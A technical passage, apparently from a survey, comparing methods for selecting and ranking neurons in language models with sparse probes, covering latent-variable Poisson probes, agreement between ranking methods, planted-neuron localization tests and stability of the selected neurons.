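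$$\text{NMI} = 1 - \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 p\left(y^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\right)}{\mathcal{H}(y)}$$

The numerator is the probe's average loss on held-out examples, and $\mathcal{H}(y)$ is the entropy of the values. The score is 0 for a probe that ignores the activations and always gives each value a probability equal to its true frequency, and 1 for a probe that always assigns probability 1 to the correct value.

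True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can be, because it depends on the probe's probabilities and a confident mistake adds a large loss. Suppose a probe is right and almost certain on nine of ten balanced examples, but gives the correct label of the tenth a probability of one in a million. That one example adds a loss of about 20 bits, so the average loss is about 2 bits and the NMI is about −1, despite 90% accuracy. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound on the information in the neurons, so a negative value indicates that the probe's probabilities are poor, but doesn't show how much information the neurons contain.

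Scoring a subset with weights meant for a larger set has the same effect. In the four-neuron example, setting F to zero in the ideal rule for E and F leaves E's weight about five times too large. The accuracy is 67%, the highest possible with E alone, but the NMI is −0.63, whereas the right weight would give an NMI of 0.13.

### One linear probe for every subset

Stańczak and colleagues train a linear probe on many random subsets of neurons, so that one set of weights works tolerably for all of them. They treat the subset C as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that the model averages over:

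$$p_\theta(y \mid h) = \sum_{C \subseteq D} p_\theta(y \mid h_C)\,p(C)$$

The prior p(C) gives every subset the same probability. For BERT, the sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so nobody can compute it. Stańczak and colleagues instead maximize a lower bound on its logarithm, using a second distribution over subsets, q(C), that they can sample from. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(C) turns the sum into an average over q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

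$$\log \sum_{C} p_\theta(y, C \mid h) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{C \sim q}\left[\log p_\theta(y, C \mid h)\right] + \mathcal{H}(q)$$

where $\mathcal{H}(q)$ is the entropy of q. The expectation favors subsets that predict well, and the entropy keeps q from settling on one of them.

Suppose only two subsets are possible, each with a prior probability of one half. The probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.74 with E and F and 0.55 with A and B. The exact log-likelihood is log 0.645, or −0.439. If q also gives each subset one half, the bound is −0.449.

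The simplest choice for q is Poisson sampling, which includes each neuron independently, as if by flipping a biased coin. Neuron j has an adjustable parameter $\phi_j$ and an inclusion probability

$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{\phi_j}}{1+e^{\phi_j}}, \qquad q(C) = \prod_{j \in C} \pi_j \prod_{j \notin C} (1-\pi_j)$$

The size of the subset varies little. When each of 768 neurons is included by an independent coin flip, the standard deviation of the size is at most 14. If the coins are fair, nearly every subset has between 340 and 430 neurons, so the probe almost never trains on a subset as small as ten.

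Conditional Poisson sampling fixes the size k. *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search* (2021) describes it as flipping the same coins and rejecting every set of the wrong size. Stańczak and colleagues draw k uniformly and then choose a set of that size with probability

$$q(C \mid k) = \frac{\prod_{j \in C} e^{\phi_j}}{Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ adds up the numerator over all sets of size k. One can compute $Z_k$ without listing the sets. Each set either leaves out the last neuron or contains it, so the sum for m neurons follows from two sums for m − 1 neurons:

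$$Z_k^{(m)} = Z_k^{(m-1)} + e^{\phi_m} Z_{k-1}^{(m-1)}$$

Filling in this table takes time proportional to k times the number of neurons. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) reports the same running time for setting up a conditional Poisson sampler, whereas plain Poisson sampling needs no setup. Computing the conditional version's entropy and its gradient takes time proportional to the square of the number of neurons, so Stańczak and colleagues recommend plain Poisson sampling for large experiments.

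### A training step

1. Take a batch of labeled examples and draw five subsets from q.
2. For each subset, set all other neurons to zero and compute the log-probability of the correct labels.
3. Adjust the probe's weights along the average of the five ordinary gradients.
4. Adjust the parameters $\phi_j$ so that q favors subsets that predicted well.
5. Include the gradient of q's entropy in the update to $\phi$, multiplied by 0.01.

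Step 4 needs a trick, because one can't differentiate through a coin flip. Stańczak and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that weights the gradient of each subset's log-probability by how well that subset did. With M draws, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_\theta\left(y \mid h_{C_m}\right)\,\nabla_\phi \log q(C_m)$$

(The paper's printed version omits the 1/M.) For Poisson sampling, the gradient of log q(C) with respect to $\phi_j$ is $1-\pi_j$ if neuron j is in the subset and $-\pi_j$ if it isn't.

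Take the four neurons with fair coins, and suppose that two draws produce E and F, with a log-probability of −0.3, and A and B, with −0.6. For E, the estimate is

$$\tfrac12\left[(-0.3)(0.5) + (-0.6)(-0.5)\right] = 0.075$$

It is the same for F and −0.075 for A and B, so the step makes E and F more likely to appear and A and B less likely.

The estimate is noisy. If both draws had been E and F, it would have been −0.15 for each, and the step would have made the better pair less likely. Such errors cancel only over many steps. *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* (2024) reduces the noise with control variates, correction terms that leave the estimate's average unchanged. *SIMPLE* (2022) replaces REINFORCE with an approximate gradient computed from the derivatives of the items' inclusion probabilities.

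After training, Stańczak and colleagues run forward selection on validation data without refitting the probe.

Skipping the refits can lead to the wrong choice of neurons, because each neuron must have the same weight in every subset. The best weight for E is 0.9 alone and 4.74 beside F. If random masking keeps each neuron half of the time, it halves the effective correlations between neurons for the quadratic loss of the earlier sections, just as a ridge penalty can. The best shared weights are then 1.13 for E and −0.51 for F. With shared weights, E and F appear to have a separation of 1.53, and A and E appear to have 1.68. Even a search through every pair would therefore choose A and E, although E and F are far better when the weights are fitted to each pair.

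### Results on multilingual BERT

In the early 2020s, Stańczak and colleagues compared four probes on the output neurons of multilingual BERT. They used 29 pairs of a language and a grammatical property, covering Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. For each subset size, they drew 100 random subsets, so the comparison measures how well each probe handles an arbitrary subset, not how well it selects one. The linear probe trains on all neurons at once, like the one Dalvi and colleagues used. Each cell gives the average NMI, then the average accuracy.

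| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 / 66% | 0.18 / 73% | 0.31 / 78% | 0.54 / 86% | 0.71 / 93% |
| Poisson | −0.18 / 62% | 0.03 / 70% | 0.22 / 77% | 0.53 / 86% | 0.71 / 94% |
| Linear | −0.28 / 51% | −0.18 / 59% | −0.06 / 65% | 0.24 / 77% | 0.78 / 95% |
| Gaussian | −0.15 / 69% | −1.20 / 80% | −3.97 / 84% | −61.70 / 88% | −1,067 / 87% |

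Conditional Poisson sampling gives the best NMI at every subset size below the full 768 neurons. Its lead over plain Poisson sampling is largest for small subsets, probably because plain Poisson sampling rarely produces them in training. The linear probe has the highest NMI with all 768 neurons, the only set it was trained on.

The Gaussian probe has the highest accuracy up to 250 neurons, but its probabilities are badly calibrated, so its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A few very poor results account for much of its low average NMI. At 100 neurons, its average NMI is −3.97, yet it still beat the conditional Poisson probe in 30% of comparisons. At 10 neurons, the two were even. A researcher who needs only a predicted label might reasonably choose the Gaussian probe. But its overconfidence matters when selecting neurons by log-likelihood, because it can make a useful neuron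 look harmful.

When forward selection chose the neurons, the Gaussian and conditional Poisson probes scored about equally for small sets, but the Gaussian probe scored far lower for larger ones.

To measure how much sharing weights lowers performance, Stańczak and colleagues retrained a probe for every subset on six of the 29 combinations. With 100 neurons, retraining gave an NMI of 0.52, compared with 0.35 for the shared conditional Poisson probe. With 10 neurons, it gave 0.10, compared with 0.04. The shared probe's NMI was thus about two thirds of the retrained value at 100 neurons but only two fifths at 10, so it approximates retraining least well at the sizes that matter most for sparse probing. Making the shared probe nonlinear closed part of the gap at 100 neurons, raising its NMI to about 0.44.

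### The same neurons in different languages

Fast selection made it practical to compare many languages. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) used the Poisson probe to choose 50 output neurons for each of 14 grammatical categories in up to 43 languages. It studied multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, another multilingual model. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their chosen neurons, compared with about 6.5% expected for two random sets of 50 from BERT's 768 neurons.

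In multilingual BERT, the overlap in neurons between languages was statistically significant for number in 40% of language pairs, for case in only 10%, and for mood in none. Related languages shared more neurons, and so did languages with more training data. Grammatical categories with many possible values tended to show less overlap.

*Same Neurons, Different Languages* concludes that larger models share fewer neurons between languages, but the evidence is mixed. The proportion of language pairs with significant overlap fell for most categories between the base and large versions of XLM-R, but it rose from 51% to 74% for number and from 27% to 70% for parts of speech, which have the most pairs. Part of that rise may be because the larger model has more neurons, so any given overlap is less likely to occur by chance.

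The 20% figure may understate how much the languages share. If neurons A and B carry almost the same signal in every language, forward selection could pick A for Spanish and B for French, leaving out the other each time. A ranking by mean difference would list both neurons in both languages. This could help explain why Antverg and Belinkov found much more overlap with Probeless, and little consistency across languages with the Gaussian probe.

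In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) applied the Poisson probe to three versions of BLOOM, a multilingual text generator. The versions have up to 1.7 billion parameters and are the largest models probed this way in these studies. At several points in training, they selected 50 of the 1,024 to 2,048 output neurons in a layer. They also trained each version on a task in English and tested it in other languages. The models tended to do better in languages that shared more neurons with English, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.72.

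Some of that correlation may come from failures in training. The overlap fell almost to zero at one point in the training of each of the two smaller models. At that point, both models performed close to chance in other languages and got worse in English too. A model whose training had failed would score low on both overlap and transfer even if shared neurons didn't help transfer. Wang, Minervini and Ponti also report that the smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, but chance overlap is twice as high with 1,024 neurons as with 2,048.

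*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) ranks neurons differently but supports their finding that the overlap for number and gender in the smallest BLOOM model peaked at layers 13 and 17 of 25. It finds the most sharing in layers 10 to 17 of the same model, and a similar pattern in the 7.1-billion-parameter version.

### What a posterior over subsets could offer

A posterior would show how strongly the data favor one support over another. Suppose exactly one of the four neurons belongs in the support and all four are equally likely beforehand. In a typical balanced sample of 200 examples, the posterior would give A about 86%, B 12% and E 2%, whereas an exact solver would return only A.

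For larger supports, a neuron's posterior inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets that contain it. The usual model has a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve. *Uncertainty-Aware Sparse Identification of Dynamical Systems via Bayesian Model Averaging* (2026) uses this kind of prior and suggests keeping the variables whose inclusion probability passes a threshold such as 0.5.

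Selecting the variables whose inclusion probability is at least 0.5 can fail when several variables are nearly identical. *Optimal predictive model selection* gives an example with k almost identical variables, any one of which predicts well. If the candidate models contain at most one of them, each variable gets an inclusion probability of about 1/k. When k is three or more, none reaches 0.5, so the rule selects none of them.

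A uniform prior over all subsets has the opposite problem. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) points out that duplicating a variable multiplies the number of models that contain it, which makes its inclusion almost certain. With ten copies of a neuron, the prior probability of including at least one is 99.9%. The latent-variable probe uses this uniform prior.

Geneticists face the same difficulty when neighboring gene variants are strongly correlated, and they have a method that reports the alternatives as a group. *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) builds on a model that adds up several effects, each caused by exactly one variable. For every effect, the method computes the probability that each variable is the cause. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025)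 explains that a credible set is then formed by adding variables, from most to least probable, until their total probability passes a chosen level, such as 95%. In the example with one neuron, the set would contain A and B. For a claim about location, this is more useful than A alone because it shows that the data aren't enough to determine which of the two neurons belongs in the support.

The latent-variable probe doesn't provide this information. Its distribution q looks like a posterior over supports, but in the model each example has its own subset, and a single q covers them all. If q could take any form, training with fixed probe weights would give each subset a probability proportional to

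$$\exp\left(\frac{\bar\ell(C)}{0.01}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell(C)$ is the average log-likelihood per example and 0.01 is the factor on the entropy. For a posterior over one support shared by all N examples, the exponent would be $N\,\bar\ell(C)$. Suppose that two sets differ by 0.01 in average log-likelihood. Then q favors the better one by 2.7 to 1, however much data there is, while the posterior would favor it by about 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 examples. The values of $\pi_j$ are therefore not probabilities that a neuron belongs in the support.

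Poisson sampling includes each dimension independently, so it also can't represent always including exactly one of two duplicates. If A and B each have an inclusion probability of one half, it includes both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. In any case, Stańczak and colleagues use q only for training, and the forward selection that follows returns a single list.

Statisticians are actively studying how to draw supports from a real posterior. *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions* (2025) uses conditional Poisson draws as one step in sampling a spike-and-slab posterior. In a large language model, such a sampler might find a very large number of plausible supports. In one comparison in *NeuroActiSep*, selected neurons predicted hallucinations better than random neurons from the same layers only for sets of up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model and 128 in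 a Llama model.

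## How far the methods agree and how to judge a ranking

Selection methods often return different lists of neurons for the same concept. The usual way to choose between two lists is to train a probe on the top k neurons of each and prefer the list with the more accurate probe. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking, since a probe can be strong enough to score well on badly chosen neurons or too weak to make use of good ones.

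### Separating the probe from the ranking

Suppose that one researcher ranks the four example neurons by mean difference, keeps A and B, and uses a crude probe that ignores correlations and weights each neuron by its mean difference. Its accuracy is 69%. Another researcher prunes down to E and F, fits an ordinary linear probe and gets 85%. The 16-point gap could come from the neurons or from the probe, so the natural check is to try both probes on both pairs:

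| Pair | Crude probe | Ordinary linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 69% | 69% |
| E, F | 67% | 85% |

E and F are the better pair only for a probe that can use F to cancel noise in E. With the crude probe, they do slightly worse than A and B, and the ordinary probe does no better than the crude one on A and B. The 16 points come from using E and F with the ordinary probe, which neither researcher could have known from a single score.

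Antverg and Belinkov ran this kind of check on multilingual BERT. They ranked a layer's 768 output neurons in three ways: by mean difference, by greedy selection with the Gaussian probe, and by each neuron's average absolute weight over all labels in a linear probe. The original linear-probe procedure of Dalvi and colleagues gives every label an equal number of places in the ranking, so useless neurons can rank high when a label has only two important ones.

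They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst neurons came first, and added a random order. They tested each of the seven resulting rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, using up to 150 neurons. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, covering nine languages, 13 attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12.

In almost half of the 156 cases, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some of these, once the sets were large enough, the Gaussian probe beat the linear probe with its best neurons, even when the Gaussian probe used neurons in random or reversed order. In others, the Gaussian probe performed so poorly that the linear probe beat it with neurons in random or reversed order. These proportions are approximate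 because Antverg and Belinkov sorted the cases with a clustering algorithm set to find three groups.

In most of the part-of-speech cases, the Gaussian probe won with poor neurons. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorization, which is easy for parts of speech with few distinct words, such as pronouns.

### Which ranking won

Comparing rankings under the same probe is fairer. In this comparison, each probe did significantly better with neurons chosen by any of the three rankings than with random neurons, and better with random neurons than with a reversed ranking, so all three rankings passed a minimum test.

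Which ranking worked better depended on the number of neurons selected. The linear probe did significantly better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own at 10 neurons, but better with its own at 50 or 150. Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons: greedy selection considers every possible set of one neuron but a shrinking share of larger sets, and the Gaussian method undervalues informative neurons whose activations aren't bell-shaped.

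They conclude that the Gaussian ranking is best for small sets and the linear ranking for large ones. The claim about large sets holds only for a linear probe, since in the same significance tests the Gaussian probe did better with the Gaussian ranking at all three sizes. As with E and F, a ranking's value depends partly on how well it matches the probe.

Antverg and Belinkov say mean difference usually does worse than the other two rankings, but with 10 neurons it beat the linear ranking under both probes. This fits the results on Pythia models, where mean difference beat a lasso ranking for probes with one or two neurons.

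Gurnee and colleagues took the simpler precaution of refitting the same kind of logistic probe after every selection method. That is enough for someone who plans to use a logistic probe, but neurons like H, which need a curved boundary, would still look worthless.

Comparing selected neurons with random ones can also give different results on different data. In *NeuroActiSep*, the neurons selected from a Qwen model predicted hallucinations on TriviaQA better than random neurons from the same layers at every set size, but in a second comparison they did not beat random neurons at any size.

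### Scoring a method by its agreement with others

Fan and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a probe. They assume that neurons found by several methods are more informative than neurons found by only one, so they score each method by how well its choices match the others'. They compared mean difference, intersection over union, lasso, ridge, elastic net and the Gaussian ranking on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, each with 12 layers of 768 output neurons. The concepts included 20 parts of speech.

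Let $S_m$ be the top s neurons of method m. The overlap of two methods is the Jaccard similarity of their lists:

$$o(m_1, m_2) = \frac{|S_{m_1} \cap S_{m_2}|}{|S_{m_1} \cup S_{m_2}|}$$

Two lists of ten that share five neurons have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. A method's AvgOverlap is its mean overlap with each of the other methods:

$$\text{AvgOverlap}(m_i) = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{j \neq i} o(m_i, m_j)$$

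where M is the number of methods. The second score, NeuronVote, also takes account of the order within each list. Every other method gives points to its top neurons, with more points for higher places:

$$\text{points}(n) = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(s - \text{position of } n \text{ in } S_{m_j}\right)$$

The s neurons with the most points form a consensus list, $S_{\text{best}}$, and NeuronVote is $o(S_{m_i}, S_{\text{best}})$. (The paper describes the sort as ascending, which would put the least popular neurons first.)

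The table gives both scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. The last two columns give the accuracy of a linear probe on each method's top neurons, averaged over all layers. Fan and colleagues balanced the classes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Ranking | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
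| Mean difference | 0.27 | 0.53 | 92% | 96% |
| Elastic net | 0.26 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Lasso | 0.24 | 0.47 | 93% | 96% |
| Ridge | 0.18 | 0.36 | 95% | 98% |
| Intersection over union | 0.16 | 0.37 | 91% | 95% |
| Gaussian | 0.09 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.02 | 81% | 92% |

Mean difference came first on both scores, and Fan and colleagues recommend it as the most consistent method.

### What "over 60%" refers to

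According to the paper's abstract, the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but that figure describes only the pairs that agree most. In BERT, elastic net shared up to 66% of its top neurons with mean difference and up to 64% with lasso, while mean difference and lasso shared up to 55%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. Intersection over union and mean difference shared at most 30%, although both score neurons one at a time.

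The mean of the six AvgOverlap scores is 0.20, which for lists of equal length means that a typical pair shares about a third of its neurons. This is still about ten times the overlap expected by chance. (The pairwise percentages may not be in the same unit. Fan and colleagues define them as plain intersections, but random lists of these lengths would then share about 4%, and the paper reports less than 3%. If 66% is a plain intersection, the Jaccard similarity is 0.49.)

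The agreement at the top of the table is also less surprising because mean difference, lasso and elastic net are related, though Fan and colleagues stress how different they are as methods. The lasso starts from the neuron with the largest mean difference. The elastic net adds a ridge term that moves it closer to a filter, which may explain why it agreed slightly more with mean difference than with the lasso.

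Antverg and Belinkov found a similar pattern in multilingual BERT. The mean difference and linear rankings overlapped the most in most cases. In every case, more neurons appeared in the top 100 of all three rankings than the 1.7 expected by chance.

Overlap is harder to interpret when lists differ in length. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* compares a lasso with a filter that scores each neuron by its own AUC. For six text generators, the two methods' lists had Jaccard similarities between 0.05 and 0.19, and the paper concludes that the methods choose largely different neurons. But for four of the generators, the filter's list was 4 to 13 times as long as the lasso's. If one list is 13 times as long as the other, the similarity can't exceed 0.08, even if the longer list contains every neuron on the shorter one.

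The comparison for text written by GPT-2 is more informative, because the lists contained 85 and 86 neurons. A similarity of at most 0.19 means they shared no more than 27. Two random lists of that size would share about one, so both methods were responding to the same signal, but each left out at least two thirds of the neurons the other selected.

### The last layer

Agreement fell sharply for lasso and elastic net at the end of the network. Between layers 6 and 12, elastic net's NeuronVote score for parts of speech fell from 0.54 to 0.39 in BERT and from 0.53 to 0.37 in XLM-R. Lasso's fell from 0.47 to 0.27 in XLM-R. Mean difference's score fell less, from 0.55 to 0.52 in BERT and from 0.59 to 0.50 in XLM-R, and ridge's rose slightly in RoBERTa and XLM-R.

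Fan and colleagues attribute this to high correlation among neurons in the last layer. They infer the correlation largely from the scores, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose ten neurons carry almost the same signal and each list has ten places. Mean difference lists all ten. The lasso keeps one and fills the other nine places with different neurons. The lists then share one of 19 distinct neurons, an overlap of about 0.05, even though both methods found the signal.

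The smaller drop may show only that mean difference does nothing to avoid duplicates, though Fan and colleagues take it as further evidence that the method is reliable.

### Good neurons that few methods choose

The two studies seem to conflict. The Gaussian ranking gave Antverg and Belinkov the best probes with 10 neurons, but it agreed least with the other methods in Fan and colleagues' comparison. Fan and colleagues' own results show a similar mismatch for ridge, which selected the neurons that gave the most accurate probes but agreed less with the other methods than the lasso did.

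Fan and colleagues' figures give little support to their argument that accuracy is biased towards methods that themselves use a classifier. The lasso, like ridge, uses a classifier, but its probes were at most one percentage point more accurate than those for mean difference. The thirty neurons chosen by ridge made the best probe. This counts against Fan and colleagues' suggestion that ridge picks correlated neurons with redundant information, since thirty such neurons would make a poor probe.

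Ridge may also have selected pairs like E and F, which come first in a ranking by weight under a weak penalty and last in a ranking by mean difference. The two lists would then have little in common, and ridge's would give the better probe. Nobody has checked whether this explains the results on BERT, but counting how many of ridge's top neurons have small mean differences could test it.

List length may be part of the answer for the Gaussian ranking. Its advantage under a linear probe had disappeared by 50 neurons, and Fan and colleagues average over lists of 10, 30 and 50. Greedy selection also skips neurons that repeat information from those already selected, which lowers its overlap with methods that include them. Neurons like H are probably not the whole explanation, because the linear probe also did better with the Gaussian method's first ten neurons.

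Fan and colleagues link the low agreement to Antverg and Belinkov's finding that the Gaussian method memorizes words. This inference confuses the probe with the ranking, which the crossed design was meant to separate, because Antverg and Belinkov attribute memorization to the probe, not the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov's other experiments provide better evidence against the Gaussian ranking. Changing the neurons it selected usually had less of the intended effect on the model's output than changing those selected by mean difference.

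### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Agreement between methods is good evidence for a ranking when their mistakes are independent. But these methods all use the same activations and labels, so any fault in the data affects them all. For example, badly chosen negative examples can make every method select the same wrong neurons.

Methods that agree more with the others can even be less accurate. Suppose four methods vote in the four-neuron example, each choosing two neurons. The elastic net has the strong ridge term from the earlier example, and the last method ranks neurons by their weights under a weak ridge penalty.

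| Method | Choice | AvgOverlap | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | A, B | 0.44 | 69% |
| Elastic net | A, B | 0.44 | 69% |
| Lasso | A, E | 0.33 | 75% |
| Weak ridge | E, F | 0.11 | 85% |

The methods with the most support have the worst pair, because two of the four voters make the same mistake. An invented example shows only that this can happen, but Fan and colleagues also warn that a "lobby" of methods with nearly identical rankings could skew the vote, and that a method that finds an entirely different set of neurons would score badly. Their remedy is to include many diverse methods, and they consider the second case more theoretical than practical.

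The paper's own case study shows how a method that closely resembles an existing one can do well. It ranks neurons by a new score, the mean difference divided by the range of the neuron's activations on examples with the concept. In layer 6 of BERT, the new method had a NeuronVote of 0.48, compared with 0.41 for ridge, and it agreed most with mean difference. The paper presents the high NeuronVote as a reason for confidence in the new method, but much of it could come from the method's similarity to mean difference.

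They repeated the vote with different groups of methods to see how much the result depends on the voters. Mean difference won 12 of the 15 contests. It lost to elastic net by 0.45 to 0.52 when the lasso was the only voter, but won by 0.27 to 0.23 when only Gaussian, ridge and intersection over union voted, so its central position doesn't depend on the lasso's vote. Changing the voters can't show whether the most central ranking is also the most correct.

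### Tests on newer models

Both studies used models with 768 output neurons per layer, far fewer than the feedforward neurons that researchers now search. Cavus and colleagues found that on Gemma 3 4B, ridge's top neurons included at most a quarter of the lasso's, which suggests that these two methods still disagree.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested agreement more directly on Llama 3, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Their methods rank rows of the models' weight matrices by importance to the model's output in general. Each row produces one number. Because the rankings aren't specific to a concept, the results bear on consensus as a principle and only indirectly on concept probes. To check a ranking, they set the lowest-ranked rows to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text.

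Three simple methods score rows by weight size, average activation, or a combination of weights and inputs. In the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these methods had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 when each picked 30% of the rows. Chance would give 0.18. The attribution methods, which estimate each row's contribution to the output, agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.63 to 0.68. Yet the attribution methods performed far better. Removing the 30% of rows they ranked lowest gave perplexities of 98 and 830, compared with about 140,000 for average activation and 360,000 for the combination of weights and inputs. In the feedforward layers, the simple methods agreed with one another less, with a similarity of only 0.44.

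Agreement between the two good methods was more useful. Averaging their rankings reduced the perplexity to 66. Removing only the rows that both put in the bottom 30% reduced it to 11, though some of that gain may come from removing fewer rows, since the two lists only partly overlap. Eswar and colleagues also found that removing rows only one of the two methods had rated important did more damage than removing the top rows of the combined ranking. This difference means little in practice, because perplexity was in the millions both times and the model was unusable either way.

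Another experiment used the two attribution methods to find rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests. Both succeeded, though their lists had few rows in common. Two lists can differ almost completely and both be right when a network holds the same information in several places.

### Planting the answer in advance

A more decisive test is to put information into known neurons and see which methods find them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this for memorized text. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known after the models' training, such as a new variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's feedforward neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested how well five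 methods could find those neurons.

Two of the methods learn a mask over all the neurons together, keeping as few as possible while the model still recites the sentence. One uses a lasso penalty, and the other pushes each neuron's mask value towards fully on or fully off. The other three score each neuron separately, by the harm done by removing it, by its integrated gradient (a measure of its contribution to the output), or by the size of its activation times the length of its output vector (the numerator of the CETT score). The table shows the percentage of planted neurons each method found when 0.1% of neurons were planted and the method could name 0.1% of each layer.

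| Method | GPT-2, 124M | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-or-off mask | 56 | 48 | 49 | 46 |
| Lasso mask | 59 | 35 | 48 | 49 |
| Removal, one at a time | 54 | 14 | 17 | – |
| Integrated gradient | 54 | 14 | 18 | 29 |
| Activation times length | 11 | 8 | 22 | 34 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Two of the individual scores nearly matched the masks in the smallest model, but the masks did clearly better in the larger models. This suggests that results from small models may understate the advantage of choosing neurons jointly. Even the best method missed about half of the planted neurons in Pythia 6.9B.

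Chang and colleagues also ran a test that needs no planted answer. They switched off the neurons each method had chosen for a passage memorized in ordinary training, then checked whether the model forgot the passage. This test ranked the five methods in the same order as the planted test, which is some reason to trust it when the true location is unknown. But the models also forgot other memorized passages, so the chosen neurons were not specific to one passage.

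These experiments test which neurons produce a sentence, while a concept probe tests which neurons predict a label. A planted test for probes would need activations in which known neurons encode known concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), built to test sparse autoencoders, comes close. Its artificial activations contain 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, including features that occur together and features that are special cases of others. One type of autoencoder that picks its units greedily by matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better without learning the true features. Similarly, a probe can gain accuracy without finding the right neurons.

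The data can't be used to grade neuron rankings as they are, because each feature points in a nearly random direction, which spreads it over all 768 coordinates and leaves no small set of correct neurons. A benchmark for sparse probes would have to place some features in a few chosen neurons and give those neurons correlated partners, like B for A and F for E.

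## Testing whether the selected neurons are stable

To test whether a list of neurons is stable, a researcher can check whether the same method returns the same list from another sample of text. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, call an algorithm unstable if a small change in the data leads to large changes in what it selects. Randomness inside the algorithm can also cause large changes. The test requires only one selection method and, unlike tests that plant a known answer, works on ordinary activations.

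### How often neurons change places

In the four-neuron example, B can outrank A by chance, because its true mean difference is only 0.05 smaller. With m examples in each class and a correlation r between the two neurons, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\cdot 2(1-r)}$$

With 100 examples per class, this is 0.063, so B outranks A in about 21% of samples. With 1,000 per class, it is 0.02, and B outranks A in under 1% of samples.

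The correlation between A and B makes their order steadier because their sampling errors mostly cancel. B and E are also 0.05 apart but independent, so E outranks B in about 40% of samples with 100 examples per class, and still in 21% with 1,000 per class.

Correlation between neurons A and B makes the next step unstable, because a method that avoids redundancy keeps whichever one happens to rank higher and drops the other.

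In forward selection with k = 2, the second neuron selected can depend on the first. The algorithm starts with A, B or E, depending on the sample. After A or B it adds E, but after E it adds F, because F cancels E's noise. With 100 examples per class, it selects A and E in about 55% of samples, E and F in 30%, and B and E in 15%. Two researchers with separate samples would get different pairs more often than not.

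### Rerunning the whole selection

Few researchers have several independent datasets, so they resample the one they have:

1. Draw a new training set from the old one. A bootstrap sample has as many examples as the original, drawn with replacement. The alternative is a random half, drawn without replacement.
2. Repeat every step that used the data, including scaling, any preliminary filter, and the choice of penalty or k.
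3. Record the support.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times and compare the supports.

If a researcher computes the filter once on all the data, every run starts from the same shortlist, which makes the supports look more alike than they should. When several rows come from the same question or document, the researcher should draw whole questions or documents instead of single rows.

A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original examples, some repeated, and any two bootstrap samples share many examples. The two halves of a random split share none, so they behave like two fresh samples of half the size. But smaller samples give less stable results. With 100 examples per class, each half has 50 per class, and B outranks A in about 29% of halves instead of 21%. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) makes the general point that half-samples estimate how often a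 method would select a variable from n/2 examples, which can differ from how often it would do so from n.

Resampling must also exclude the test data. Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, resamples separately within each training fold of a cross-validation, so the examples used for scoring never influence the selection.

### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of stability is the average Jaccard similarity over all pairs of runs. The supports {A, E} and {B, E} share one of three distinct neurons, so their similarity is 0.33. In the forward-selection example, the average is about 0.61 with 100 examples per class and 0.92 with 1,000.

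Jaccard similarity depends on the size of the support as well as the number of neurons replaced. Replacing one neuron lowers it from 1 to 0.82 in a support of ten neurons and to 0.60 in a support of four.

Jaccard similarity also ignores overlap that would occur by chance. The consistency index corrects for this. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed it after noting that forward selection can return different sequences of variables from different splits of the same data. Gopakumar, Tran and colleagues (2014), in *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records*, write it as

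$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

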